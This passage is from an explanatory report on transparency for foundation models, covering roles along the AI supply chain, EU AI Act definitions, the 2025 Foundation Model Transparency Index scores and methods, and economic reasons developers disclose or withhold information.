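# Transparency measures for foundation models: what developers, deployers, regulators and users can be told, and what stands in the way

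## Who makes, supplies and uses a foundation model, and what each needs to know

A foundation model is an AI model that a company trains on a very large and varied body of data, and that it or others can then adapt to many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, describes foundation models as general-purpose technologies that take large amounts of data and computing power to produce. Transparency means that people outside the company can find out what they need to know about a model: what went into it, what it does well and badly, on what terms they may use it, and what happens once people use it.

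Most organisations that rely on a foundation model had no part in making it. One company trains the model, another may sell access to it, a third builds a product on it and a fourth uses the product, sometimes on people who have never heard of the other three. Each company holds information that someone else in the chain needs.

### From training to use

A foundation model's developer is the company that trains and releases it. The developer gathers text, images and code from the web, licensed collections, its own users, paid workers and other AI models. It trains the model on large numbers of specialised chips, tests the result and adds safeguards before release. By then the developer knows much that nobody can work out just by using the model, such as what the data contained, how much computing the training took and which tests went badly.

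Some customers buy directly from the developer. Others go through a distributor, a company that offers models it may not have built. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) lists the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Azure and the model-sharing site Hugging Face as distributors. A downstream developer builds a product or system on someone else's model, and a deployer uses it in its own work. The end user is the person who operates the system. The affected person, often someone else, is the person the system produces a result about.

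*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) treats AI supply as a network rather than a chain, because one company often plays several parts (OpenAI does research, supplies models and runs a chatbot) and some things flow back to suppliers, as when developers use data from users to improve a model. The paper uses over 13,000 public documents to identify relationships among about 9,700 organisations. It warns that its coverage is densest around the large model makers from which its search began, and that public documents leave out private deals. The public can therefore find out only part of who supplies whom.

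### A tool for screening job applicants

A hypothetical small software firm sells a tool that ranks job applicants. The firm rents a model through a cloud platform rather than training its own. It sends the model each CV with the job description and a page of instructions, then turns the reply into a score from 0 to 100 with two sentences of reasons. An employer buys the tool. Each morning, one of its recruiters opens the ranked list and calls the people near the top, so an applicant in 212th place hears nothing.

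| Party | What it knows | What it needs to know | Who holds that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Training data, computing used, test results, planned changes | That people rank applicants with its model, and how well that goes | Cloud platform, screening firm, employer |
| Cloud platform (distributor) | Who its customers are and how much they use | The model's limits and licence terms; what customers use it for | Developer; screening firm |
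| Screening firm (downstream developer) | Its own instructions, scoring rule and tests | Whether the model treats different groups' CVs alike; when the model will change | Developer, if it has tested for this |
| Employer (deployer) | Its vacancies, its applicants, whom it hired | How accurate the tool is on applicants like its own | Screening firm and, behind it, the developer |
| Recruiter (end user) | The ranked list and the CVs | What a score means and when to distrust it | Screening firm, employer |
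| Applicant (affected person) | Their own history, and perhaps a rejection | That a tool ranked them, on what grounds, and whom to ask for a correction | Employer, screening firm |

Some of this information may not exist. If neither the developer nor the screening firm has tested the model on CVs, they have no results to pass on, and requiring them to share what they know will not produce any.

When information exists but doesn't reach the firms that need it, contracts are much of the reason. Schnurr (2026) points out in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that a firm that reaches a model through a cloud service has a contract with the cloud service and may have none with the model's developer. The firm may not know who all its upstream suppliers are, and the suppliers may not know that their product is being put to a sensitive use, such as analysing job applications,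 one of Schnurr's examples. He wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank, in a series to which Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input, which is a reason to treat his recommendations about who should owe information to whom with more care than this description.

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point formally. It draws the chain as a graph in which each model or dataset is a node, with an arrow to anything made from it. In one example, a hiring tool, text-recognition software feeds a text extractor, which feeds a predictor of candidate quality, which feeds the finished product. The maker of a component typically knows its direct inputs and sometimes the inputs to those. If the maker knows the chain up to *m* steps back, the paper calls whatever happens among components further back a hidden interaction.

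In the invented case, the screening firm might also buy a service that converts scanned CVs into text, without knowing that its maker had trained it on much the same data as the foundation model. A gap in that data, for instance on foreign qualifications, would weaken both the conversion and the screening, and the firm would have no particular reason to look for it.

Developers can have difficulty learning how others use their models. When a developer delivers a model to Amazon Bedrock, Amazon copies the software into an account run by Amazon staff. According to AWS's *Data protection*, developers cannot access these accounts, so they cannot see the logs or customers' prompts and the responses they receive. Under these terms, the developer in the example would not learn from the platform that anyone uses its model to rank applicants.

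There are exceptions, and they have been changing. AWS's *Data retention* describes a setting that lets Bedrock keep customers' data and share it with the model's developer, and some models are available only to customers who accept it. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required everything that customers sent to or received from its most capable models to be kept for 30 days, on every platform. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* says this is for trust and safety purposes. The change affected organisations that had arranged for no data to be retained. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced an alternative that would keep the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported that by 23 November enterprise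 customers could hold prompts and responses on their own servers. Promising customers privacy also limits what the developer can know about how its models are used.

### Why people ask for transparency

Buyers need information about models to choose between them. The screening firm cannot sensibly pick between two models if only one developer has published error rates. Bommasani and colleagues argue more generally that transparency can help consumers, the public and policymakers make better decisions. To comply with the law, the firm may also have to show a regulator that its tool is accurate and robust, using facts that only its suppliers hold.

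Safety depends on the supplier and the firm warning each other, because the supplier may know of a coming update or an emerging risk, while the firm knows how the parts behave together in its product. The applicant needs to know that a ranking took place in order to contest it and seek redress. Researchers want enough detail to repeat a developer's tests and study a model's effects.

The competition argument for transparency is that customers who can compare models are harder to lock in to one supplier. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes how an application built around one model's quirks becomes costly to move to another, which makes it more important for customers to know about a model before they commit to it.

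These aims call for different information. Benchmark scores are of little use to the applicant, and a researcher can do little with a notice that "we use AI in recruitment".

### Documentation, disclosure and access

Documentation is a written record of how a company built a model, what the model can do and how people should use it. Disclosure means giving information to someone outside the company. Access means being able to examine a model or its data without relying on the developer's description.

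Documentation, disclosure and access can each exist without the others. Suppose the developer once tested whether its model scores identical CVs differently when the name changes, then wrote up the result and filed it without telling the screening firm. The test is documented, but the firm doesn't know the result. If an engineer at the cloud platform mentions on a call that the model does badly on CVs in Polish, the firm has received a disclosure, but it has no document to show the employer or to check against the next version. Instead of asking, the firm could use a limited form of access and send the model five thousand made-up CVs in matched pairs. It may learn more about the effect of names than the developer ever wrote down, but it would still learn nothing about the training data.

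Under a July 2026 amendment to EU law, when a company turns someone else's AI system into one that the law classes as high-risk, the original supplier will have to provide three things: technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access for purposes such as testing. The duty, which appears on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, does not apply if the supplier had clearly ruled out such a use. It will take effect when the EU's rules for high-risk systems start to apply, in December 2027 at the earliest.

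Disclosure may be public or made in confidence to a named recipient. Schnurr sorts information by sensitivity. A supplier can publish a general account of what its product does, share performance figures with a customer under a non-disclosure agreement, and disclose details such as data sourcing or security weaknesses only to a regulator or a trusted third party.

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can use to show they meet their documentation duties, relies heavily on confidential disclosure. The Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* page gives the code's text, which includes a form that marks each item for downstream developers or for the authorities. Recipients must keep the information confidential, and the code only encourages developers to consider publishing it. The law separately requires a public summary of training data, but a developer could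 follow the transparency chapter fully without the applicant being able to read any of the form.

### Open weights, interpretability and verification

Openness is different from transparency, though people often confuse the two. A model has open weights when its developer lets anyone download the weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has the weights can run, test and alter the model, but they do not come with a list of the training data or a record of failed tests.

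*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose. Developers of open models scored higher on average than developers of closed ones, though scores among open developers varied widely. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open developers, averaged 30, below the mean of about 41 for all thirteen companies.

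Interpretability is the attempt to understand how a model's internal calculations produce its answers. It differs from transparency, since a developer could publish everything it knows without knowing why the applicant came 212th, or could understand its model rather well and keep the findings to itself. The two sentences of reasons beside each score may not reflect what drove the score, because they are also the model's output. Hopkins and colleagues found that explanations become less faithful as a supply chain grows longer and wider.

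Verification means checking whether a disclosure is true. The California report, whose motto is "trust but verify", calls for publication requirements together with independent checks on companies' safety claims. Wan and colleagues found that companies tended to disclose evaluations of their models, but often with too little detail about the method for outsiders to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, and a model trained on the test questions can score well without being good at the task. If a developer advertises 95 per cent accuracy at reading CVs without giving these details, the screening firm learns little about how the model will handle future applicants.

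### The EU's names for the parties

Much of the law on this subject is European, and it uses terms differently from everyday language. The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the definitions in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Parliament and Council amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the role definitions, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

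| Plain term | EU term | How they compare |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | General-purpose AI model | A model of "significant generality" that others can build into many systems |
| Developer | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name |
| Distributor | No exact match | The Act's "distributor" supplies AI systems, so the definition does not cover a cloud platform that offers only a model |
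| Downstream developer | Downstream provider | Builds a model into an AI system; the EU term also covers a company that uses its own model |
| Deployer | Deployer | Uses an AI system under its own authority; personal, non-professional use does not count |
| End user | No separate definition | The recruiter acts on behalf of the deployer |
| Affected person | Affected person | The Act covers those located in the EU, but its list of definitions has no entry for them |

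The Commission's guidelines add a working test for the first row. A model counts if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetical operations and it can generate language, images or video, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. Definitions also vary outside the law. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* uses "downstream developer" only for someone who modifies a model, for example by training it further. The screening firm only writes instructions for a model, so it would not be a downstream developer in that sense, though it is one in the table's wider sense.

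The screening firm is both a downstream provider and the provider of a high-risk system. The Act puts heavier duties on high-risk systems, which include tools that screen or filter job applications (*Deployer obligations*, from the Austrian regulator RTR). The employer, as deployer, will have to monitor the tool, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that they are subject to it (European Commission, *Article 26*). These high-risk rules will not apply to the firm or the employer until 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which gives late technical standards as one reason for the postponement.

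A company's role can also change. On Schnurr's reading, if the employer replaced the screening tool with a general-purpose chatbot to rank the CVs, it would probably become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then need much of the same information from the chatbot's supplier that the screening firm had needed from the developer.

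## How transparency is measured, and what the scores show

A developer's score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index is the number of items, from a list of 100, that the developer publicly discloses about its flagship model. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published the Index three times, in October 2023, May 2024 and, most recently, December 2025. The average score rose from 37 to 58 and then fell to about 41.

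*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary page from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, lists the fall in companies' transparency scores first among its key findings. Much of that fall came from a change in which companies were assessed, and the 2025 test was also different.

### How the team awards points

Each indicator has a name, a short question, notes on what earns the point and a sample answer. Wan and colleagues wrote the 2025 indicators between January and March of that year, then asked AI researchers and the project's advisory board to review them. The indicators fall into three domains, ranging from what goes into a model to how it is used.

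| Domain | Indicators | What they cover | Average points in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 34 | Training data, computing power, energy, staff, cost | 9.2 (27%) |
| Model | 30 | Size and design, abilities, risks, safeguards, release | 13.8 (46%) |
| Downstream | 36 | Who uses the model and for what, rules on use, monitoring, accountability | 17.8 (49%) |

In late April 2025 the team wrote to 23 companies. Seven (30 per cent) agreed to prepare a report on their own flagship model, compared with 74 per cent the year before. The team then added six companies it considered too important to omit: Anthropic and xAI because they were at the technical frontier, DeepSeek and Alibaba as leading Chinese developers, Midjourney for image models and Mistral for Europe. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, and they have no score. One company that declined said it did not see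 itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. The average therefore covers thirteen prominent companies, seven of which agreed to take part at the start, and the missing companies are not a random sample.

The seven companies had four weeks to answer all 100 questions, and could request up to two more weeks. For the other six, the team searched the companies' websites, code repositories, papers and regulatory filings, and had an AI agent do the same search. For each company, the agent found information the human searchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators, and missed information they had found on an average of eight. The 2023 edition relied on human searching alone, so its scores may have been slightly too low, although companies had a chance to object.

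Two team members then scored every answer separately. They agreed on 89.4 per cent of the 1,300 decisions and settled the other 138 by discussion. Two people who each said yes at random 41 per cent of the time would have agreed on about half, so the criteria seem clear enough to apply.

Finally, each company received its draft scores and had a week to reply, which often led to long email exchanges and video calls. On average, companies clarified or corrected about 19 answers and gained nearly 10 points by doing so. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points.

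### Two indicators, from question to score

To earn the data-size point, a developer must state how much data it used to build its model, in suitable units and to at least one significant figure. It must give separate amounts for text, images and other types of data. Data that it collected but did not use doesn't count. The sample answer lists three trillion tokens (fragments of words) of text, a million images and 500,000 hours of audio.

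Companies can earn one point for disclosing the size of their training data. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* shows that IBM earned it in 2025 by answering that it had trained its Granite 3 model with 8 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* lists OpenAI's answer as "Not disclosed" and its score as 0. Five of the thirteen companies earned the point that year. The question was nearly the same in 2024, when IBM earned the point with a figure of 2.5 trillion tokens, according to Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024).

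Another indicator covers how much the model is used through each of its five largest distribution channels, in queries per month, according to the notes. IBM gave no number, replying that its own terms forbid it from accessing outside customers' usage data, even on watsonx.ai, a platform it owns and runs. The scorers still gave IBM a 1, and they awarded it the points for the two neighbouring indicators on the basis of the same reply.

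Wan and colleagues chose this rule partly because of conversations with companies. A developer that trains on rented machines may not know how much electricity they used, but if it names the machines' owner, a regulator at least knows whom to ask. That reasoning is weaker when the developer owns the platform. The rule also makes the totals for a topic easy to misread. IBM scored 80 per cent on usage data and Writer, an American company that sells to businesses, scored 100 per cent, yet no company published detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model.

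The scorers did not accept every reply of this kind. IBM said it could not name its five largest business users because it lacked usage data, but they gave it a 0 because it could have ranked its customers by revenue. They could also be strict about wording. When asked how it acquires training data, Google said it used "most of these industry methods" and then described its data, beginning with "for example". According to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google lost the point partly because those two words left readers unable to tell whether the list was complete.

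A company earns points for disclosing its practices, even if those practices are poor. For example, it can earn the point on legal protection for outside researchers by stating clearly that it offers none.

### The 2025 scores

| Company | Score in 2025 | Change since 2024 | Change since 2023 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 | – | Company |
| Writer | 72 | +16 | – | Company |
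| AI21 Labs | 66 | Down by less than 10 | +41 | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | +10 | Index team |
| Google | 41 | −6 | +1 | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | +27 | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | −13 | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | – | – | Index team |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | −23 | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | – | – | Index team |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | – | Index team |
| Midjourney | 14 | – | – | Index team |
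| xAI | 14 | – | – | Index team |

A dash means the company had no score in the earlier edition. One passage of the paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but the published average is consistent only with scores of 46 and 31.

IBM scored 95, the highest score in any edition, and earned six points that no other company did. The scores are for models from early 2025, such as OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, as listed in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). All three companies have since replaced these models.

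Companies disclosed the least about the properties of their training data, earning 15 per cent of the available points. The indicators in this category cover the data's size, languages and subject matter, and whether outsiders can examine or rebuild it. Eight companies earned no points on them. The next lowest scores were for usage data (25 per cent), computing power (26 per cent), the model's impact after release (29 per cent) and data acquisition (31 per cent). Ten companies published none of the key figures on the environmental impact of training. Only IBM and Writer disclosed what their models cost to build, which was about $10 million for IBM's and $7–8 million for Writer's.

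Companies disclosed much more about their rules. All thirteen published terms of use and a log of changes to the model, and on average they earned 69 per cent of the points on acceptable-use policies. The firm that screens job applicants could easily find out what a developer forbids it to do. If it worried about CVs in Polish, it would find it harder to learn whether the training data contained any Polish. IBM's report does help, because it gives shares for twelve languages. Polish is not among them, though IBM could not identify the language of 6.9 per cent of its documents.

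### Did transparency fall in 2025?

The average score fell from 58 to 41 in about eighteen months, but three changes in the Index make it hard to conclude from the averages that the industry became much more secretive.

In 2025 the team kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged. Fifty-five were new, and the other 36 came from altering, splitting or merging old ones. Many became harder. In 2024 a company could earn a point for clearly describing several capabilities, even if the description was incomplete, so "text generation" might count towards it. In 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for in the later stages of development. It also had to release the code and prompts to earn a point for a test that outsiders can repeat. Some questions became easier, because the team asked about the five largest data sources instead of all of them and gave credit for saying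 that another party held the answer. A company that disclosed the same facts in both years could therefore have received different scores, and the 2025 reports would have to be rescored on the old questions to measure the difference.

The set of companies also changed. Fourteen developers had scores in 2024 and thirteen in 2025, but only nine were in both editions. The four newcomers, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5. The nine that returned averaged about 49, only five or six points below their 2024 average. Roughly two-thirds of the 17-point fall therefore came from the change in companies.

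That smaller fall was spread unevenly across the companies. Meta and Mistral lost 66 points between them, while the other seven rose slightly on average. That average rose because IBM and Writer improved, and the other five all slipped. Most companies that the team scored twice did worse the second time, usually by a little.

The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the six that didn't averaged 25. A company writing its own report can publish facts that no search would find, such as how it organises its staff. On 59 per cent of the upstream indicators, only companies that had written their own reports earned a point. Companies that decline to take part may also be more secretive anyway. Wan and colleagues tested this with six indicators that cover things that are public by nature, such as downloadable weights or published terms of use, where writing a report should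 make no difference. Companies with their own reports averaged 4.6 out of six and the others 3.5, so both explanations probably hold. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, which must account for some of its fall from 55 to 18.

The same effect helped produce the high average of 2024. The first edition used only what companies had already made public. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the second edition, scored 14 developers on the same 100 indicators, but the team asked them to submit reports. Companies used those reports to release new information on 16.6 indicators on average. The public benefited, since anyone can read the reports online, but part of the rise in scores came from the team's request for information.

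Better evidence of a decline comes from specific facts that companies stopped publishing. In 2024 AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data, the computing power it had used, its energy use and its carbon emissions, but in 2025 it gave none of these. OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power. Meta had published the number of chips it trained on, but for its newer model it gave only their type and the total hours they ran. Amazon had said it would tell customers about a new version of its model and give them time to move. In 2025 it said it does not publish its versioning protocol, a change that would matter to the screening firm, though its Bedrock platform marks each model's stage in its life cycle.

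These cases don't depend on averages or on which companies were in the sample. But they compare different models, and Wan and colleagues offer them as examples, without counting losses against gains. There were also gains in what companies disclosed about protecting their model's weights from theft, which eight of the thirteen described. An earlier study had found that most companies that had publicly committed to protecting their weights had published nothing on the subject.

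Criticism from outside the Index is consistent with the losses. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called Google's six-page document on Gemini 2.5 Pro late and "meager". Google denied breaking its commitments and promised a fuller technical report, which it later cited in its answers for the Index.

From 2023 to 2025, however, the average score of the six companies in all three editions rose by about seven points, although the changed questions affect this comparison too. The companies' order almost reversed, with Meta and OpenAI falling from the top two places among the six to the bottom two, and AI21 Labs and Anthropic rising from near the bottom to the top. The evidence supports the claim that several large developers now disclose less about their newest models than they did about older ones, but not the claim that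 the industry's transparency fell by 17 points.

A more recent but narrower study, the *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* from the non-profit Partnership on AI, covers how 13 organisations publicly document what happens after they release a model. It finds uneven progress, at a time when developers increasingly share information privately.

### Equal weights, unchecked answers and effort

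Every indicator is worth one point, regardless of its importance. All the companies publish terms of use and none tells buyers how far its training data overlapped with the tests, but either disclosure would earn the same point. Equal weighting also lets a single fact count several times. IBM said that it had commissioned no new data from human workers, which earned it three points, for the sources of such data, the instructions to workers and their conditions. That answer is informative, but a company that does employ such workers has to publish much more to earn the same points.

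The choice of weights affects some comparisons between companies more than others. Anthropic earned 13 points that OpenAI missed, and OpenAI earned only two that Anthropic missed, so almost any sensible set of weights would leave Anthropic ahead. Google, with 41 points, earned ten that Amazon missed, and Amazon, with 39, earned eight that Google missed, so different weights could reverse their order. The team publishes the scores by topic and the companies' full answers, so readers can apply their own priorities. The screening firm could look up the dozen answers that affect it and ignore the total.

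A more serious objection is that a company can earn points for statements nobody has checked. The scorers judge whether an answer meets the criteria, and they have no access to the company's records. IBM's figures show how far an outsider can get with arithmetic. A common rule of thumb puts the computing needed to train a language model at six operations for each parameter and each token. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens:

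6 × (8 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (12 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 5.76 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations

IBM reported 5.66 × 10<sup>23</sup>, which is within two per cent. Its figures for time fit less well. IBM said that it trained the model on 768 chips over 120 days, using 832,102 chip-hours. If all the chips had run throughout, the total would have been about 2.2 million:

768 chips × 24 hours × 120 days = 2,211,840 chip-hours

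The difference may have a simple explanation, such as long pauses or chips shared with another model, but IBM's answers do not give one. The scorers awarded the points for both duration and hardware without mentioning the difference. The figures also describe Granite 3.0, while the Index lists Granite 3.3 as the model it covers.

None of this suggests that IBM misled anyone, and outsiders could notice the mismatch only because IBM published so much. A company that answers "not disclosed" gives them nothing to test. The 2025 indicators partly address the objection by giving separate points for releasing the code and prompts that let others repeat a company's tests. Two companies earned these points for tests of capabilities, one for tests of risks and none for tests of safeguards.

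Wan and colleagues acknowledge that scores also reflect how much work a company puts into the Index. In 2025 they gave companies a sample answer for each question for the first time, and almost every one of IBM's answers follows the sample's format. A company with staff to spare can gain points that an equally open but busier one would miss. Scores rose by nearly 10 points on average during the reply period, which is more than the gap between Anthropic and Google.

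Their defence is that the Index is meant to change what companies do as well as measure it. If a company publishes its energy use because it was sent a questionnaire, the public still learns the figure. That is a good argument for running the Index, but it doesn't make the scores better measures of how open a company is without being asked.

Stanford has a potential conflict of interest, because the institute that houses the project has partnerships with several of the companies being scored, including IBM and Google. Wan and colleagues state that these relationships did not affect the scores, and Google's score of 41 shows no sign of special treatment.

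For some companies, a high transparency score is worth the work. IBM is selling Granite to businesses that want to know what they are buying, and IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* advertises the company's score of 95 and its 23-point lead over the next company.

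## Why developers disclose less than others ask for

According to a well-known argument in economics, almost every seller should volunteer information, because buyers will assume that a silent seller has something to hide. Most foundation model developers don't do this, though IBM does. They say that rivals could copy them, that attackers could exploit what they publish, and that the work takes up staff time.

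### Why buyers should treat silence as bad news

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a salesman who knows several facts about his product. He can withhold facts, but he can't lie, because the buyer could check. The buyer knows he wants to sell as much as possible, so she assumes that anything he leaves out is unfavourable. He therefore does best by telling her everything. Sanford Grossman published the same result that year.

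Economists use the term "unravelling" for the process by which several sellers disclose in turn. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, explain that the best seller discloses first, to stand out. Buyers then expect less of the sellers who stay silent, which gives the next best seller the same reason to disclose, and so on down to the worst.

In an invented example, four developers sell models of quality 20, 40, 60 and 80. Buyers know the four levels but not which developer has which, so they pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If all four developers stay silent, each receives the average, 50. The best developer publishes its results to receive 80 instead. Buyers now expect 40 from the other three, so the developer with 60 publishes too. Buyers then expect 30 from the remaining two, so the developer with 40 also publishes. The last developer receives 20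 whether it publishes or not, so no developer gains by staying silent.

### What a cost of disclosure changes

In 1983 the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia added a cost to this argument. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu, 2015) sets out Verrecchia's model, in which a manager has news about a company's value. Publishing the news lowers that value by a fixed amount, because competitors and others can use it. The manager therefore publishes only news above a threshold, which rises with the cost. Investors who hear nothing can't tell whether the news is bad or just not good enough to publish, so they no longer assume the worst.

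The same thing happens in the invented market if each developer has to pay to disclose:

| Cost of disclosing | Who discloses | Why the next developer stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80, 60 and 40 | The developer with 20 receives 20 either way |
| 15 | 80 and 60 | The developer with 40 would keep 25 by disclosing and receives 30 by staying silent |
| 25 | 80 | The developer with 60 would keep 35 and receives 40 |
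| 35 | Nobody | The developer with 80 would keep 45 and receives 50 |

These results assume that all four developers start out silent and that the best one decides first. At each positive cost, an outcome in which one more developer discloses is also stable. At a cost of 35, for instance, if buyers already expect the best developer to publish, they will pay only 40 for a silent developer's model, so the best developer publishes and keeps 45. Verrecchia's model has a single outcome because quality can take any value on a bell curve. But in a market with few sellers, buyers' expectations could determine whether a developer publishes. This is an argument for an index that makes publishing look normal.

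*Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) describes Verrecchia's later result that companies disclose more readily when their information is precise, because withholding it does them more harm. A developer should therefore feel more pressure to publish its model's score on a standard test than its own rough assessment of the same ability.

When developers stay silent because disclosure costs too much, buyers as a group aren't necessarily worse off. If disclosure costs 25, buyers pay 80 for the best model and 40 for each of the other three, or 200 in all. If a law made all four developers publish, buyers would pay 20, 40, 60 and 80, which is also 200, but the developers would spend 75 more on disclosure. Dranove and Jin cite a 1982 paper by Jovanovic showing that compulsory disclosure is excessive when cost is the only reason for silence. Disclosure is worth its cost only if the information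 changes what somebody does, for example by helping the firm that screens job applicants choose a model that reads CVs well.

### Whether the argument fits foundation models

Unravelling requires that buyers can check what sellers claim. Buyers can check some claims about a foundation model by using it. The screening firm can measure a model's speed and its accuracy on the firm's own CVs, so a developer has little to gain by exaggerating them. The firm can't check a statement about training data or energy use this way. Even published test scores are hard to verify, because few companies release what outsiders need to repeat the tests. If buyers can't tell true claims from false ones, an honest developer gains little by disclosing.

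Buyers also have to notice silence and draw the right conclusion from it, and many people don't. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a simple game in which one player held private information and chose whether to show it to another. Players showed favourable information and withheld the rest, and many recipients were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. If buyers in the invented market always paid 50 for a silent developer's model, the two worst developers would stay silent even when disclosure was free, and buyers would pay 50 for models worth 30 on average. A company that chooses a foundation model once every year or two gets little feedback to correct this mistake.

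Sellers can also take advantage of limited attention. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few facts, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. Developers' disclosures look similar. Wan and colleagues found that twelve of the thirteen companies published results on their models' capabilities, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. They suggest that capability results help to sell a model, while risk results could expose a company to lawsuits.

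The assumption that buyers value the information fits worst. Researchers and people who live near data centres may want to know how much energy a model used, but most buyers would pay the same with or without that information, so a developer loses no sales by withholding it. Rejected job applicants don't buy the model at all. Some information could even reduce demand for every company's product. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers, none of which wanted to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, even if some cigarettes were less harmful than others. Developers that trained on copyrighted books may be in a similar position, with the added risk of being sued.

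A developer with good results may also worry that publishing them could create pressure to publish the next results, which might be worse. Wan and colleagues count AI21 Labs' silence about its energy use as a step backwards only because the company had published the figure a year earlier.

### Copying, attacks and staff time

Companies differ in how much they explain their silence. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic's entry in the Index gives the same reason, that the information is proprietary and the company withholds it to protect its competitive advantage and intellectual property. Amazon acknowledged that it did not disclose the information for 33 indicators. Google did so for 30, and for some of them it gave specific reasons. Each of the usual reasons is more convincing for some items than for others:

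| Reason for silence | More convincing for | Less convincing for |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals could copy the model | The mixture of training data, methods of filtering it, detailed design, training code | Pay of data workers, overlap between training data and tests, rules on keeping customers' data |
| Attackers could use the information | Exact web pages collected, unfixed weaknesses, prompts that got past the safeguards | Overall success rates of safeguards, languages in the training data, number of accounts banned |
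| It takes too much staff time | Figures that the company would have to collect from suppliers, such as water use | Test results and policies that the company already has in writing |

Google's argument about copying is partly about combinations of facts. It says that figures for computing power and model size could give competitors an idea of its approach, and that several such figures together could reveal more. The arithmetic supports Google. By the rule of six operations for each parameter and token, anyone who knows the computing power and the amount of data can work out the size of the model. With IBM's published figures:

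5.66 × 10<sup>23</sup> ÷ (6 × 12 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 7.9 × 10<sup>9</sup> parameters

The true figure is about 8 billion. If IBM had rounded both numbers to one significant figure, the estimate would have been less accurate, at 10 billion. Knowing a model's size is also not nearly enough to build it, because the result depends on how the developer chose and filtered the data and on many details of training.

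Energy use is a harder case because a rival that knew which chips a developer used could estimate the computing power from the energy figure. A company can reduce that risk by publishing a range, as AI21 Labs did in 2024 when it reported using 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours.

Other companies' disclosures show how much a developer can disclose. According to AI Snake Oil's *How Transparent Are Foundation Model Developers?* (2023), 82 of the 100 indicators in the first edition of the Index were each satisfied by at least one developer. In 2025 IBM satisfied every indicator on data, computing power and other inputs. But IBM's model is small, so its methods are probably worth less to a rival than those behind the leading models. Wan and colleagues found that developers were most secretive about the models that outsiders believe took the most computing power to train. This would make sense if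 they were protecting valuable secrets, but also if companies with the most capable models had less need to reassure customers.

The danger of copying is a much stronger reason to keep information from rivals than from a regulator or a customer who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

Google's security argument concerns data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material where a developer is likely to collect it. A list of the exact pages a developer's software visits could help such an attacker. Knowing what share of the training data is in Polish would help the attacker much less, though the screening firm might find it useful.

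Developers can safely describe some security matters in general terms. Anthropic and Google both cite security as a reason for not disclosing information on other indicators, yet both explain how they protect their models' weights from theft. Their behaviour supports Wan and colleagues' argument that disclosure at this level of detail does little or no harm to security.

Companies have a better case for withholding the details of their safeguard tests, because attackers could use the prompts that defeat a safeguard until the developer fixed the weakness. Publishing overall results is less risky, yet only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI reported how well their safeguards work. Letting outsiders examine a model's weights directly also risks leaks.

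Answering the Index's questions takes work, because companies have to gather facts from different teams and decide which to release. In 2025 they could reuse little from the year before, since most of the questions had changed. The work is harder for a small company than for a large one.

If staff time were the main obstacle, however, large companies should score much higher than small ones. Wan and colleagues count six of the companies as established technology firms and seven as start-ups. By the published scores, the established firms averaged 41 and the start-ups 40. Wan and colleagues place xAI with the established firms because it now includes the social network X. Counting it as a start-up changes the averages to 46 and 37, which is still a modest gap. Lack of staff also can't explain why Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia declined to take part, since the much smaller AI21 Labs and Writer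 wrote full reports.

### Which kinds of company disclose more
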